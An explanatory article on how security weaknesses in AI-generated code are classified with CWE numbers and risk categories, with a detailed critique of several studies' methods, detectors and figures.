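# Which security weaknesses AI code generators produce most often, and why missing input validation and encoding lead many counts

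## CWE types and the risk categories they are grouped into

AI code generators are language models that write computer programs from descriptions in ordinary language. Much of their code works, but some of it contains security weaknesses, which are mistakes that can let an outsider read private data, change it or take over the machine. To learn which weaknesses are most common, researchers generate or collect large numbers of programs and count the weaknesses they find. Missing input validation and missing output encoding lead several of these counts. Input validation is missing when a program does not check that incoming data has an allowed form. Output encoding is missing when a program sends data to a database or web browser without making sure that the receiver will treat it as text and not as instructions. In some 2026 tests of whole applications, access control problems and exposed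 secrets ranked ahead of both.

The disagreement comes partly from the code and partly from choices researchers make when they classify their findings. They usually label each finding with a number from a public catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), and then count the findings under a handful of broader categories, with room for choice at both steps.

### The CWE list

The CWE is a list of the kinds of mistake that make software and hardware insecure. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, manages it, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency sponsors it. The list went public in 2006. Version 5.0, released on 28 October 2026, has 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). Each has a number, a definition, suggested repairs and links to related entries, and most have code examples. CWE-79, for instance, is cross-site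 scripting, in which a program puts a user's text into a web page in a way that means the browser may run it as a script.

A weakness is a kind of mistake, and a vulnerability is a particular weakness in a particular program that an attacker can use. MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge* explains that vulnerability information shows where a problem has appeared, while weakness information helps to explain what allowed it. Known vulnerabilities in distributed software usually get a public identifier, a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. MITRE's *CWE-918* gives the example of LMDeploy, a toolkit for running language models, which would fetch an image from any web address a user supplied. In April 2026 attackers used LMDeploy to probe other machines for open ports. The vulnerability is CVE-2026-33626, and the weakness is CWE-918, server-side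 request forgery, which many other programs also contain. Code samples newly generated by a model have no users and no CVE numbers, so studies that test these samples count CWE types.

The entries nest inside one another on four levels:

- A pillar is little more than a theme. CWE-707, improper neutralization, covers failures to make data safe or check that it is safe.
- A class is narrower but still independent of any language or technology. Under CWE-707 sits CWE-74, injection, where another component reads data as instructions.
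- A base entry has enough detail to suggest how to detect and prevent the mistake. Cross-site scripting, CWE-79, is a base entry under CWE-74.
- A variant belongs to a certain type of product, usually with a specific language or technology. CWE-80, under CWE-79, is the basic form of cross-site scripting, in which the program lets script tags through.

All four labels would correctly describe the same faulty line, so two researchers can record the same mistake under different CWE numbers. A ranking that lists a class next to a base entry compares a broad category with a narrower one. MITRE prefers the base level for recording the cause of a vulnerability.

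### From source to sink

Many weaknesses arise when a program passes untrusted data from a source, where the data enters, to a sink, where it can do harm. The following Python code is from an imaginary web page for looking up a colleague's phone number.

```python
surname = request.args["surname"]                            # source
query = "SELECT phone FROM staff WHERE surname = '" + surname + "'"
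phones = [row[0] for row in db.execute(query)]               # sink: the database
return "<p>" + surname + ": " + ", ".join(phones) + "</p>"   # sink: the browser
```

A visitor types "Smith". The program puts the name between two quotation marks in a command written in SQL, a language used to query databases. The database runs the command and returns phone numbers, which the program inserts into a web page along with the name.

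This works until somebody types a character that SQL or the browser treats as punctuation. In SQL injection (CWE-89), for example, an attacker could enter `' UNION SELECT password FROM users --` when the database has a table of users with their passwords. The apostrophe closes the quotation early, so the database reads the next words as part of the command and fetches the passwords. The double hyphen turns the leftover quotation mark into a comment. The page then shows passwords where the phone numbers should be.

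If the attacker enters a script tag instead, the text passes through the database query without effect, but the browser runs the script when it displays the page. Because the surname is part of the page's web address, the attacker can send that address to somebody else as a link, and the script runs in that person's browser when they open it. In an example from MITRE, such a link draws a fake login box on a trusted site and sends whatever the victim types to the attacker.

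### Validation and encoding

Input validation would add a check just after the source. The programmer decides what a surname may contain, say up to fifty letters, spaces, hyphens and apostrophes, and the program rejects anything else. This stops the script tag, because angle brackets are not allowed, but it does not stop the SQL attack, because the attacker's 37-character string contains only letters, spaces, hyphens and an apostrophe.

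The programmer also can't ban apostrophes, because some surnames contain them. MITRE's *CWE-20*, the entry on improper input validation, uses the example of "O'Reilly", which would pass any sensible check for a surname but can't go into a query as it stands. In the program above, searching for it would cause a database error. Deleting the apostrophe might reduce the risk of an attack, but the program would then record the wrong name.

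Output encoding deals with the problem at the sink. When the program writes the page, it replaces each left angle bracket with the characters `&lt;`, which the browser displays as a bracket and does not read as the start of a tag. For SQL, programmers can double the apostrophe, but there is a better method, the parameterized query. The program sends the command with a gap in it and supplies the name separately, so the database never looks for instructions inside the name. The last two lines become:

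```python
phones = [row[0] for row in db.execute("SELECT phone FROM staff WHERE surname = ?", [surname])]
return "<p>" + escape(surname) + ": " + escape(", ".join(phones)) + "</p>"
```

O'Reilly can now find his phone number, and the attacker's string is just a very odd surname that nobody has.

The right validation depends on what the data is supposed to be, while the right encoding depends on where the data is going. A program can therefore encode data correctly for one destination but not for another. In another MITRE example, a program prepares a new user's name for the database in a way that avoids SQL injection. Later it prints the stored name on a page without encoding it for the browser, so any script in the name runs for everyone who visits.

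Validation alone is sometimes enough to prevent injection. For example, a field that accepts only the digits 0 to 9 cannot hold an injection attack. A slightly looser rule can leave a gap. In MITRE's example, a date field accepts digits and dashes, so the value `2009-01-09--` passes. If the program pastes that value into an SQL statement, the two trailing dashes comment out the rest of the statement, which may include a security condition.

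Programmers also use filtering, or sanitization, which removes the dangerous parts of the input and keeps the rest. This is easy to get wrong. MITRE's *CWE-22* describes a program that deletes `../`, the sequence that means "go up one folder", from a file name. It deletes only the first one, so if an attacker supplies three, two remain. Shostack (2026), in *Validate, Don't Sanitize*, argues that outside web browsers a program should never attempt such repairs and should instead reject the input with a specific error message. If a program strips out slashes and then decodes the web address, for example, the code `%2F` turns into a slash after the filter has run. MITRE is less strict, and its standard advice is to reject input that does not conform "or transform it into something that does".

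Validation, encoding and filtering are different techniques, but people often use "input validation" for all of them. MITRE uses the term only for checking whether an input is already safe, without changing it.

### Weaknesses of other kinds

Some weaknesses have little to do with the path from source to sink, or lie on such a path but need a different repair.

A risky API is a library function that is unsafe by design or in the way programmers commonly call it. For example, the C function `gets` reads a line of text into a buffer but cannot check the buffer's size, so a line that is too long overwrites adjacent memory.

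An access-control error is a missing or wrong check on who may see or do something. Suppose a customer views an invoice at an address ending in 1042, changes the number to 1043 and sees somebody else's invoice because the program didn't check whose it was. Input validation and encoding would not have prevented this, since 1043 is a valid number and contains nothing to encode.

A business-logic error breaks the application's own rules. In MITRE's first example of improper input validation, a shop's code multiplies a price of 20 by whatever quantity the customer enters, so a customer who enters a negative quantity receives money instead of paying it. MITRE's classification is reasonable because a check on the quantity would have prevented the error, but a researcher with a separate category for business logic could just as reasonably put it there.

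Many counts of weaknesses rely on static analysis, in which a tool searches code without running it, often for paths that connect a source to a sink. The tool can detect a surname being passed into a query more easily than it can detect that a shop wrongly accepts an order for a negative number of books. For custom checks such as business rules, MITRE recommends that a person read the code.

### Three ways of grouping

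A ranking of fifty CWE numbers is hard to read, so researchers group the types into risk categories. They can take the categories from MITRE or a security standard, or define their own.

MITRE's *CWE List Version 5.0* arranges weaknesses in several ways. The main hierarchy, with its pillars and classes, sorts them by the behaviour that goes wrong. Another arrangement sorts them by concepts that software developers meet in their work, so path traversal comes under "File Handling Issues". MITRE calls the collections in this second arrangement groupings. Before version 5.0 it called them categories, but people kept confusing those with classes, so it changed the name. A grouping is an informal collection, not a weakness, and MITRE forbids using one to label a vulnerability.

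The OWASP Top 10 is a list of security risks for web applications from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project. The current edition dates from November 2025, according to eSecurity Planet's *OWASP Top 10 2025 Released*. Each of the ten categories has a list of CWE types. Broken access control ranks first and has 40 types, and CPO Magazine reports that 3.73% of the applications tested had at least one of them. MITRE publishes OWASP's lists alongside its own hierarchy in *Weaknesses in OWASP Top Ten RC1 (2025)*, but has reservations about them because they mix levels of the hierarchy. For example, *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A01:2025* includes the whole pillar of improper access control together with several narrow types on the same subject. MITRE plans to work with OWASP on improving the lists.

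Researchers who create categories for a single study often name them after the missing defence. One example is "input validation and encoding", the largest category in a study of code on GitHub, with a share of 62.7%. Such labels can cover a wide range of weaknesses. In 2005 Katrina Tsipenyuk, Brian Chess and Gary McGraw published a scheme called the Seven Pernicious Kingdoms, which included "input validation and representation" as one of its kingdoms. In MITRE's version of that scheme, improper input validation includes forged log entries, numbers that grow too large for their storage, and the classic buffer overflow, where a program copies data into a space too small for it.

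The table classifies ten common types under each approach. For MITRE, it gives each type's parent in the main hierarchy. The last column follows a simple rule that a study might adopt, which places a type under "validation and encoding" if checking or encoding the data is a standard fix.

| CWE type | MITRE's hierarchy | OWASP Top 10:2025 | Grouping by missing defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, improper input validation | Improper neutralization (707) | A05 Injection | Validation and encoding |
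| 22, path traversal | Incorrectly resolved name or reference (706) | A01 Broken access control | Validation and encoding |
| 78, operating-system command injection | Command injection (77) | A05 Injection | Validation and encoding |
| 79, cross-site scripting | Injection (74) | A05 Injection | Validation and encoding |
| 89, SQL injection | Improper neutralization in data queries (943) | A05 Injection | Validation and encoding |
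| 117, log injection | Improper encoding or escaping of output (116) | A09 Logging and alerting failures | Validation and encoding |
| 327, broken or risky cryptography | Protection mechanism failure (693) | A04 Cryptographic failures | Cryptography |
| 798, passwords or keys fixed in the code | Use of weak credentials (1391) | A07 Authentication failures | Secrets |
| 918, server-side request forgery | Unintended proxy or intermediary (441) | A01 Broken access control | Validation and encoding |
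| 1236, spreadsheet formula injection | Injection (74) | None | Validation and encoding |

Path traversal and server-side request forgery shift the most between risk categories. In path traversal, a program builds a file name from user input. In MITRE's example, a social network keeps each profile in a file named after the user, and a visitor who asks for the user `../../../etc/passwd` gets the server's password file. This is a validation problem because the program failed to check the name, and also an access-control problem because the visitor read a file that was supposed to be off limits.

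Server-side request forgery also fits under both input validation and access control. A program fetches whatever web address the user supplies, so an attacker can supply one inside the company's network that a firewall would otherwise have kept out of reach. MITRE lists input validation among the fixes, but one of its groupings puts the type under access control. MITRE's corrected code example checks the address against a list of permitted ones and prints "Invalid or unauthorized URL" if it isn't there, which covers both interpretations. OWASP gave server-side request forgery its own category, in tenth place, in the 2021 edition and merged it into broken access control in 2025.

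The way weaknesses are grouped can decide which category comes first. An application might have ten weaknesses: three cases of cross-site scripting, two of path traversal, two of server-side request forgery, and three pages with no permission check. If they are grouped by missing defence, seven are failures of validation or encoding. Under the OWASP Top 10, seven are failures of access control and three are injection.

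Smaller mismatches also matter. Log injection and cross-site scripting are much the same mistake with a different sink, but OWASP groups log injection with logging failures. Spreadsheet formula injection, where a cell that begins with an equals sign runs as a formula, is in no OWASP category, according to MITRE's *CWE-1236*. A study that reports only OWASP categories has to leave it out or assign it to a category manually.

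### The trouble with CWE-20

MITRE advises against using CWE-20, improper input validation, for real vulnerabilities, although it seems to fit many of these flaws. People often choose it when they know little about a flaw, or when a more specific entry would fit. They also use it for failures of encoding or filtering, which are not validation in MITRE's sense. The entry is very broad, directly below a pillar, and MITRE considers it "not useful for trend analysis". MITRE recommends narrower entries for validation flaws, such as CWE-1284 for a wrong quantity or CWE-1287 for the wrong type of data, and CWE-116 for missing encoding.

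Classification can also mix cause and effect. MITRE records many vulnerabilities as chains, in which one weakness leads to another. In one chain, a program does not check a username, and the username then runs as an operating system command. A researcher could file that under CWE-20, CWE-78 or both, and each choice produces a different ranking from the same code.

Static analysis tools may also report a weakness where none exists because they fail to recognise a validation check. This can happen unless the tool has been configured to identify the program's validation functions or supports the framework the program uses. A high count for CWE-20 can therefore reflect missing checks, vague labelling or checks that the tool failed to detect.

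## A study of GitHub code that puts input validation and encoding first

The 62.7% figure for input validation and encoding comes from *AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025). Researchers from Peking University and the Chinese technology company Tencent published the study in December 2025. They examined code from real projects and tried to work out which parts AI had written, whereas many earlier researchers gave models programming tasks and checked the answers for weaknesses. They concluded that AI mostly makes simple mistakes with inputs, outputs and library functions, and they suspect that models pick up these mistakes from the code they learn from.

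The percentages are easy to misread, though, and nearly all of them depend on a detector that often mistakes human code for AI code.

### From repositories to risk categories

Wang and colleagues collected two sets of code, one of them from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share projects in folders called repositories. They took the 1,000 repositories with the most stars, which users give to projects they like. For every change between January 2022 and mid-2025, they saved the versions of each altered file from before and after the change.

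The other set contains over 7,000 code changes linked to CVE numbers. The team looked up vulnerabilities on the official CVE website, searched GitHub and similar sites for the code, and checked the results by hand. Each entry pairs the vulnerable code with its fixed version.

Most code carries no record of whether a person or a model wrote it, so the team built a detector. They started with seven existing detectors for ordinary text, dropped the two weakest and combined the other five. The most precise of the five checks each file first, and if its confidence that AI wrote the code is above 0.9, the system labels the file AI. Otherwise the system averages all five scores, counting the first detector's score twice, and labels the file AI if the average is at least 0.53. For example, if the first detector gives a score of 0.3 and the other four give 0.7, the average is (2 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.7) /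 6 = 0.57, so the system labels the file AI even though the most precise detector rated it more likely to be human-written.

The study uses the same labels to attribute both vulnerabilities and their repairs to AI or humans. This method is rough because the detector could, for example, attribute a human mistake to AI if AI later rewrote the file.

Finally, the team calculated each CWE type's AI share, the proportion of its cases that the detector attributes to AI. The team then ranked the types by this share and grouped the top ones into its own risk categories.

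### What the team found

CWE-1236 had the highest AI share, at 50.7%, followed by CWE-916 at 43.1%. Among the risk categories, input validation and encoding accounted for about 62.7%, code quality and risky APIs for 20.6%, and access control and permissions for 9.6%.

The vulnerabilities attributed to AI were about as severe as those attributed to humans. On the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10, the median score was 7.00 for AI and 7.10 for humans, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.091). Attackers could reach 86.8% of the AI vulnerabilities over a network, compared with 80.8% of the human ones. A smaller share of the AI vulnerabilities required local access to the machine (6.8%, compared with 11.4%).

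Wang and colleagues infer from these results that AI's flaws "stem from pattern recognition rather than high-level logical errors". They argue that a model writing code to encode data or hash a password reproduces a familiar pattern without understanding what security requires in that context. They take the low figure for access control as a sign that complex business logic and permission bypasses are not the main problem, although a category's share doesn't by itself show the cause. They are more cautious when summing up AI's risk profile, where they write only that the flaws "may stem from" insecure patterns in the training data.

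They also say that if a model keeps making the same few mistakes, the designers of programming languages and code checkers can target those mistakes directly.

In the abstract, the team mentions stronger evidence for this explanation, which is that near-identical insecure code recurs in unrelated projects, as if a shared model had written it. But the results sections include no count of these copies and no comparison with human code, which programmers have always copied between projects.

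### A high share of a rare weakness

The detector attributes 50.7% of CWE-1236 cases (spreadsheet formula injection) to AI, but this share doesn't measure how common the weakness is in AI code. A hypothetical collection might contain 40 cases of formula injection, 20 of them from AI, and 2,000 cases of cross-site scripting, 400 of them from AI. Formula injection would have the higher AI share, 50% against 20%, but AI would have produced twenty times as many cases of cross-site scripting.

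Real vulnerability records are also spread unevenly across weakness types. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Formula Elements in a CSV File*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists 440 records from all years for CWE-1236 (formula injection). GCVE's *Use of Password Hash With Insufficient Computational Effort* lists only 199 for CWE-916 (weak password hashing). The annual number of CVE records for cross-site scripting rose by more than 3,000 in one year, according to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025). If AI wrote the code behind 8% of that increase, it would account for more than 240 cases, over half the number of formula injection records in the GCVE database.

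Shares for rare types are also less reliable because they are based on fewer cases. With 60 cases of CWE-916, for example, chance alone could move the share by about 13 percentage points in either direction.

The detector attributed half of the formula injection cases to AI, but less than a quarter of all the vulnerabilities, so AI is overrepresented among those cases. This could be because models handle spreadsheets badly, or because people often ask them to write functions that export data to spreadsheets.

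Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, compared how often weaknesses occur in a given amount of AI code and human code from the same repositories. In both groups, the two most common CWE types were variables that a program sets but never uses and code that never runs. Neither type would stand out in a ranking by AI share if humans and AI produced it equally often.

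The study also gives two CWE numbers names that don't match MITRE's. Wang and colleagues call CWE-1236 "Use of Incorrectly Escaped Output", but MITRE uses that number only for spreadsheet formulas in exported data files. They call CWE-916 "Use of a Broken or Risky Cryptographic Algorithm", which is MITRE's name for CWE-327. MITRE's CWE-916 covers storing passwords with a method that runs too quickly, which lets an attacker who steals the database test enormous numbers of guesses.

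The two highest shares concern the narrow tasks of exporting spreadsheets and storing passwords if the numbers are right, or output encoding and cryptography in general if the names are right. The team's explanation fits the names better because it refers to encoding, escaping and cryptographic functions as a whole.

### What the 62.7% is a percentage of

The 62.7% figure is probably not a share of CWE types, although Wang and colleagues' wording suggests that it is. They write that most of the top-ranked CWE types fall under input validation and encoding or under code quality and risky APIs, and they give the percentages in brackets. If these were shares of types, 62.7%, 20.6% and 9.6% would each be a whole number of types divided by the same total. The smallest total that produces all three percentages after rounding is 209, with 131, 43 and 20 types in the three categories, and a list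 of top-ranked types is unlikely to be that long.

The percentages more likely refer to cases, which would mean that 62.7% of the AI vulnerabilities within the top-ranked types involve validation or encoding. The team may instead have added up the AI shares of the types in each category. Formula injection would then count more than twice as much as a type with an AI share of 20%, no matter how many cases of each there were.

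Whichever reading is right, the percentages cover only the weakness types with the highest AI shares. A weakness that AI produces very often would be missing from the list if humans produced it even more often.

There is no matching breakdown for human code either. Cross-site scripting ranks first in MITRE's 2025 list of the most dangerous weaknesses, which draws on 39,080 CVE records, whether people or AI wrote the code. Validation and encoding failures might therefore be the most common vulnerabilities in human code too, and the 62.7% would then be weak evidence of a problem specific to AI.

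### Correcting for the detector's errors

Wang and colleagues tested their combined detector using about 80,000 files, half written by humans and half by AI. The human files came from GitHub changes made between 2008 and 2010, long before language models could write useful code. The team generated the AI files by giving 165 programming tasks to 11 models. They used 30% of the files to compare existing detectors and the other 70% to evaluate the combined detector.

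The combined detector was correct for 71.6% of the files it labelled AI-generated (its precision), and it found 72.2% of all the AI-generated files (its recall).

These two figures are enough to calculate how often the detector mislabels human code. In a sample of 1,000 AI files and 1,000 human files, it would correctly label 722 of the AI files. Those make up 71.6% of all the files it labels as AI, so it labels 722 / 0.716 = 1,008 files as AI in total. The other 286 are human files, which makes the false-positive rate 28.6%.

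The damage from the detector's errors depends on how much of the code AI wrote. If AI wrote 200 of 1,000 files, the detector would correctly label 144 of them as AI but would also mislabel 229 human-written files as AI, so most of the files it labeled as AI would be human-written.

It is possible to correct an observed share for these errors. If *s* is the true AI share of a group of files, then:

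observed share = 0.722*s* + 0.286(1 − *s*)

Solving for *s* gives:

*s* = (observed share − 0.286) / 0.436

The table applies this formula to results from the study.

| Group | Observed AI share | Corrected AI share |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-1236 | 50.7% | 51% |
| TypeScript files | 45.4% | 39% |
| CWE-916 | 43.1% | 33% |
| Documentation | 38.6% | 23% |
| Core program logic | 34.5% | 13% |
| C files | 27.3% | Below zero |
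| Java files | 25.4% | Below zero |
| All vulnerabilities | Under 25% | Below zero |
| Test code | 22.3% | Below zero |
| Configuration and data files | 9.7% | Below zero |

The share for CWE-1236 barely changes because, at that share, the detector misses about as many AI files as it wrongly adds. The share for CWE-916 drops by ten percentage points.

Five of the corrected shares are negative, which is impossible. A detector with a false-positive rate of 28.6% would label 28.6% of the code as AI-written even if humans had written all of it, so it should never report a much lower share for a large group of files.

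### Whether the error rates carry over to real code

The impossible values show that the detector's error rates on real projects differ from those on the test files, although the correction assumes they are the same. For example, the detector attributed only 9.7% of configuration and data files to AI, so its false-positive rate on those files must be far below 28.6%.

The differences between repositories are larger still. The detector labelled about 4% of files as AI in the ten repositories with the lowest AI shares, and about 93% in the ten with the highest. Even if AI had written every file in the highest ten, a detector with a recall of 72.2% would have labelled only that share of them as AI.

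Error rates could therefore also differ between CWE types. If the false-positive rate on password code were 10% and recall stayed the same, the true AI share for CWE-916 would be 53%, not 33%. The corrected figures show roughly how much the results depend on the detector, but they are not reliable estimates of the true shares.

The choice of test files might explain some of the variation. Code for web pages and applications made up 56% of the AI files but only 26% of the human ones. A detector that tended to label web code as AI would do fairly well on this test. On real projects, it would exaggerate AI's share of typical web weaknesses and of vulnerabilities that attackers can reach over a network. The gap between 86.8% and 80.8% could arise this way even if AI code were no more exposed than human code. But random labelling errors would make the two groups look more alike than they are,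 so the real gap could also be wider. For the same reason, the similar severity scores are only weak evidence that AI and human vulnerabilities are equally severe.

The age of the human code is another problem, because programming styles and languages have changed since 2010. TypeScript had the highest AI share of any language, but the human test files can't include any because Microsoft didn't release it until 2012. When Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a detector for Python in *Who is using AI to code?*, they took most of their human examples from 2018 but added some from 2022 and 2024 to allow for similar changes in style.

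The team's description of its detector also conflicts with its reported results. As described, the first stage can only add AI labels, because any file it doesn't label goes on to the second stage. Removing the first stage should therefore lower recall or leave it unchanged. Wang and colleagues instead report that recall rose from 0.722 to 0.997, and that the detector then labelled nearly everything as AI. They may have changed something else at the same time, such as the weights or the cut-off, but the paper doesn't mention any other change.

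Other research gives reason to doubt that any detector's test results will hold elsewhere. *AICD Bench* (2026), a large test for detectors of AI-generated code, found that they perform poorly on unfamiliar models, languages and kinds of program. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) points out that detectors also need a cut-off score, and that the best one varies between datasets and is hard to set without human-labelled examples.

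In *From Tokens to Files*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well six statistical detectors, four of them designed for ordinary text, could identify AI-written code. On average, the detectors did about as well as guessing. The researchers' own detector, trained on code, did much better. They set it to allow about 1% false positives, and it mislabelled between 0.55% and 0.81% of 19,445 human-written files from repositories created before 2022. This strict setting also made it miss about half of the files that AI had written or changed in their main test set.

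Wang and colleagues acknowledge that several of their main findings depend on the accuracy of their detector. They did not analyse its errors in depth because their main interest was the effect of AI code on software projects and their security. They leave measuring how the errors affect their conclusions to future work.

### Where the study contradicts itself

Wang and colleagues give conflicting answers on whether AI introduces more vulnerabilities than it fixes. They subtract AI's share of fixes from its share of introduced vulnerabilities. The result is positive for every language they analysed, from 0.4 percentage points for Rust to 7.6 for C#, so AI introduced more than it fixed. Yet in the same section, they describe AI's net effect on security as "relatively positive", and then as negative.

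A later section compares AI's share of fixes with its share of introduced vulnerabilities over time. The share of fixes was three to five percentage points higher throughout 2022 and remained higher for most of 2023. It also grew faster in 2025.

These results are hard to reconcile. Every vulnerability in the collection has one vulnerable and one repaired version. If AI introduced more vulnerabilities than it fixed in every language, it must also have done so overall, so it could not have fixed more than it introduced in every period. The two sections may use different data or define the shares differently, but Wang and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

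Tencent Technical Engineering's *How Safe Is AI-Generated Code?* supports the more favourable answer. It is an undated, condensed repost of an article about what appears to be the same research. In 9.4% of fixes, AI code replaced human code, and in 3% to 5%, human code replaced AI code. AI's share would then be about four to six points higher after the fixes than before. But the article gives no details of its method, and a difference of a few points is small given the detector's high error rates. A security fix often changes only a few lines, so a file scoring near the cut-off could go from "human" to "AI" after a trivial edit.

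The study is also inconsistent about where programmers use AI. According to the abstract, AI code is concentrated in tests, documentation and other routine work, while people still write most of the core logic. But in the results, core logic has a higher AI share (34.5%) than test code (22.3%).

The figures for the total amount of AI code are also inconsistent. The AI share of files was between 25% and 45% in every language. Elsewhere, Wang and colleagues put AI's "contribution" at 60% to 68% throughout 2022, without defining the term. This seems very high, since ChatGPT did not appear until the end of November that year. Daniotti and colleagues estimated that AI wrote none of the Python functions by US programmers in 2020 and about 30% by the end of 2024. Their estimate also comes from a detector and covers only Python, but it is no more than about half of the 2022 figure, even after two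 more years of growth.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by studying code whose origin is recorded. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) uses the records that five coding assistants leave in a project's change history. Mao and colleagues searched for comments in which programmers credit an AI tool. They checked 100 of the functions they collected this way, and 87 were AI code. Both methods miss unlabelled AI code, and programmers who disclose their use of AI may not be typical of those who use it.

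## What other counts of AI-written code find

Wang and colleagues needed a detector because they studied code of unknown origin. Other researchers have counted weaknesses in code they had good reason to think a model wrote. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, searched GitHub for files with comments crediting an AI tool. Fu, Liang and colleagues had done much the same on a smaller scale for *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2025). Secure Code Warrior, a security training company, had models build the same application many times for its *AI Trust Index*. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, compared functions from human projects with AI versions of the same functions.

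| Count | Code | Languages | Models or tools | Detection | Leading CWE types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schreiber and Tippe | 7,703 GitHub files | Python, JavaScript, TypeScript | Mostly ChatGPT | CodeQL | 563, unused variable |
| Fu and colleagues | 733 GitHub snippets | Python, JavaScript | Copilot, CodeWhisperer, Codeium | Several static analysis tools | 330, predictable random values; 94, code injection; 79, cross-site scripting |
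| Secure Code Warrior, July 2026 | 1,760 versions of one application | 11 frameworks, including ones for Java, Python, C# and C | 16 recent models | Semgrep, Bearer and Bandit, then an AI check | 532, sensitive data in log files; 79, cross-site scripting; 798, fixed passwords or keys |
| Cotroneo and colleagues, Python | 285,249 functions per model | Python | GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder | Semgrep | 78, operating-system command injection (754, poor checks for unusual conditions, for Qwen) |
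| Cotroneo and colleagues, Java | 221,795 functions per model | Java | The same three | Semgrep | 532, sensitive data in log files |

A validation or encoding weakness comes first only in the Python half of Cotroneo and colleagues' study, where it leads for two of the three models.

### Files that credit an AI tool

In February 2024, Schreiber and Tippe searched for phrases such as "by ChatGPT" and "using GitHub Copilot" and got 82,413 results. They removed duplicates, text files and very short files, and kept the 7,703 that were in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. They then dropped 586 files in which the phrase wasn't in a comment. In the remaining files, CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis tool, found 4,241 weaknesses of 77 CWE types. All of these were in 861 files, and the other 87.9% had none.

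The most frequent type is CWE-563, unused variables, which was also one of the two most common in Mao and colleagues' study. It accounts for 136 of the 238 findings in Copilot's Python files. Attackers can rarely exploit an unused variable or code that never runs, another frequent finding. The total of 4,241 is therefore much higher than the number of weaknesses an attacker could exploit.

Missing validation and encoding do appear further down. The five most frequent weakness types in ChatGPT's TypeScript files include missing input validation, missing output encoding and log injection, but CodeQL made only 104 findings in those files, 13 of them for input validation. Several of the leading types in ChatGPT's JavaScript involve missing limits, for example on login attempts.

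The comments are a rough guide to authorship. Schreiber and Tippe treat everything after the comment as AI code, so if a programmer notes that ChatGPT wrote a ten-line function, they count the rest of the file as ChatGPT's too. The median distance from the comment to the first security finding was 43 lines, and some of the code in between could be human-written. Schreiber and Tippe also suspect that students, less experienced programmers and projects with strict documentation rules are overrepresented in their files.

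The paper's comparison of tools is harder to trust. It reports one finding per 1,739 lines for Copilot's Python and one per 399 lines for ChatGPT's, which makes Copilot look far safer. Dividing the paper's totals reverses the order, giving one per 163 lines for Copilot and one per 229 for ChatGPT. Averaging file by file might explain the difference, but the paper doesn't say how it averaged.

Fu and colleagues found weaknesses of 43 types, affecting 29.5% of Python snippets and 24.2% of JavaScript snippets. Schreiber and Tippe found much lower rates for ChatGPT, 16% and 9%, possibly because they used one scanner and Fu and colleagues used several. Both studies are mainly of historical interest because newer models have replaced the ones that wrote this code.

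### One application, built 1,760 times

The July 2026 edition of the *AI Trust Index* covers much newer models. Secure Code Warrior and RMIT University in Australia designed the test and ran it on six models, and the company later extended it to 16. Each model wrote an expense-management application with logins, file uploads, payments and a database. It wrote the application ten times in each of 11 frameworks, which are ready-made foundations for applications. Three scanners searched the code, and an AI agent checked each finding in context.

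This count produced more than 27,000 confirmed findings of 86 types, or about 15 per application. Nearly a third (8,543) were CWE-532, sensitive data in log files. For example, a program might log each failed login along with the password the user typed. Cross-site scripting came second with 2,949 findings, and passwords or keys written directly into the code came third with 1,348.

These are counts of places in the code, so an application that logs a password in twelve places adds twelve to the total. A ranking by the number of applications affected could be different.

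Secure Code Warrior has a commercial interest in the results because it sells training in secure programming and software for controlling how companies use AI to write code. Its press release (Secure Code Warrior, 2026) presents the findings as a reason for security managers to adopt this kind of oversight. The company therefore has a motive to emphasise the total, although this would not obviously lead it to favour log files over cross-site scripting.

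Secure Code Warrior relaunched its *AI Trust Index* (2026) on 17 November with results for 32 models, replacing those from July. The models now work on their own inside a program that lets them read and edit files, whereas in July other AI agents planned and supervised the work. The application, frameworks and scanners are the same, but the company considers the two sets of results not comparable and no longer shows the July ones.

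### Whether human code has the same weaknesses

A weakness that is common in AI code may be just as common in human code. Secure Code Warrior describes the most common flaw it found as a common human error too, but no human programmers built the expenses application for comparison, so its data can't show whether AI makes the error more often than people do.

Cotroneo and colleagues started with human-written functions, each with a short description by its programmer, from nearly 17,000 GitHub projects. Models wrote their own versions from the descriptions. The ChatGPT versions, generated with GPT-3.5 in April 2023, came from an existing dataset, and the team added versions by DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder. They then ran Semgrep, a scanner that looks for patterns in source code, with all its security rules for Python and Java.

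| Finding | Human | ChatGPT | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions with a weakness | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Command injection (78), Python | 2,243 | 13,419 | 10,908 | 7,318 |
| Poor checks for unusual conditions (754), Python | 13,157 | 1,539 | 0 | 8,214 |
| SQL injection (89), Python | 1,152 | 1,294 | 1,305 | 1,179 |
| Java functions with a weakness | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
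| Sensitive data in log files (532), Java | 3,736 | 6,915 | 30,031 | 9,271 |
| SQL injection (89), Java | 1,208 | 1,874 | 2,731 | 903 |

In Python, command injection is common in AI code, occurring three to six times as often as in human code. SQL injection is about equally common in both. In Java, sensitive data in log files is the most common weakness for all three models and for humans. It makes up 32% of the findings in human code and 23% of those in ChatGPT's, even though ChatGPT's code has nearly twice as many cases of it.

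The gap in command injection may partly reflect that the models had less of the project to work with than the human programmers did. A human could run a command through a helper function elsewhere in the project, while a model given only a description and the function's first line would have to run the command directly, which Semgrep is more likely to detect. But the AI functions were much shorter, averaging four to seven lines in Python against 13 for humans, so the gap per line is larger than the table shows.

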